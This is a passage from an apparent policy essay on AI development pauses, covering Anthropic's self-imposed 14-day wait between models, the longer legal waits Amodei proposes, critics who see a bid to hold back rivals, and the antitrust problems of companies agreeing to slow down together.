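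The 14-day wait is also modest. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days and each immediately began to help with the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lengthen it by at most 67% to 100%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei argues that even a short wait gives people some time to study a new model before it starts work on its successor.

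How a company uses a pause may matter more than how long it lasts, as it did in Gan's simulation, where most of the benefit came from safety research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers could slow its capability work for longer than the delay. But the number of issues doesn't indicate their severity, and Anthropic hasn't shown how much harder its weights are to steal.

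### Whether companies want rules that bind their rivals

Critics of Amodei's essay saw it as an attempt to hold other companies back. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules designed for laboratories that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. A post republished by Freedom Bunker accuses Anthropic of missing its schedule, calling the delay moral restraint, and then asking the government to make competitors wait too. David Sacks, who advises Trump, said that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

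The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself but wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. When the leading American companies are only a few months apart, a wait of that length would use up much of any lead, and it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

But the gap has an innocent explanation. A company that fears both a catastrophe and being overtaken will accept a small limit alone and a larger one if its rivals accept it too. A company that only wants to slow its competitors will ask for the same law, so the request is weak evidence of which kind of company is making it. The details of the proposal count somewhat in Anthropic's favour. Incumbents that want protection often ask for one national rule that overrides stricter local ones, whereas Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on. Amodei also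 says that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

### Competition law

American companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to produce less or launch products later most severely. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding competitively, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

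Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Zuckerberg's word "cartel" points to the same legal difficulty.

A one-sided limit mostly avoids antitrust risk. A company may delay its own model for any reason, and if a rival sees this and independently does the same, there is no agreement between them. The law therefore gives companies a reason to hold back separately, even where a mutual limit would reduce the danger more.

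Conditional offers are legally riskier than unconditional ones. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell the company's main rival the terms on which Valassis would end a price war. An AI company that publicly promised to slow down if a named competitor did so too might invite a similar complaint. In Lindskold and Finch's experiment, an unconditional promise to cooperate worked better than a conditional one, so the legally safer announcement may also be more persuasive.

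Shared safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared timetable, especially if each company still decides when to train and release its models. A perplexity threshold falls in between, because it would be a safety standard that also limits how good the product can be. Congress could remove the doubt by imposing the limit itself or by exempting safety agreements from the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act is a precedent, since it already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises.
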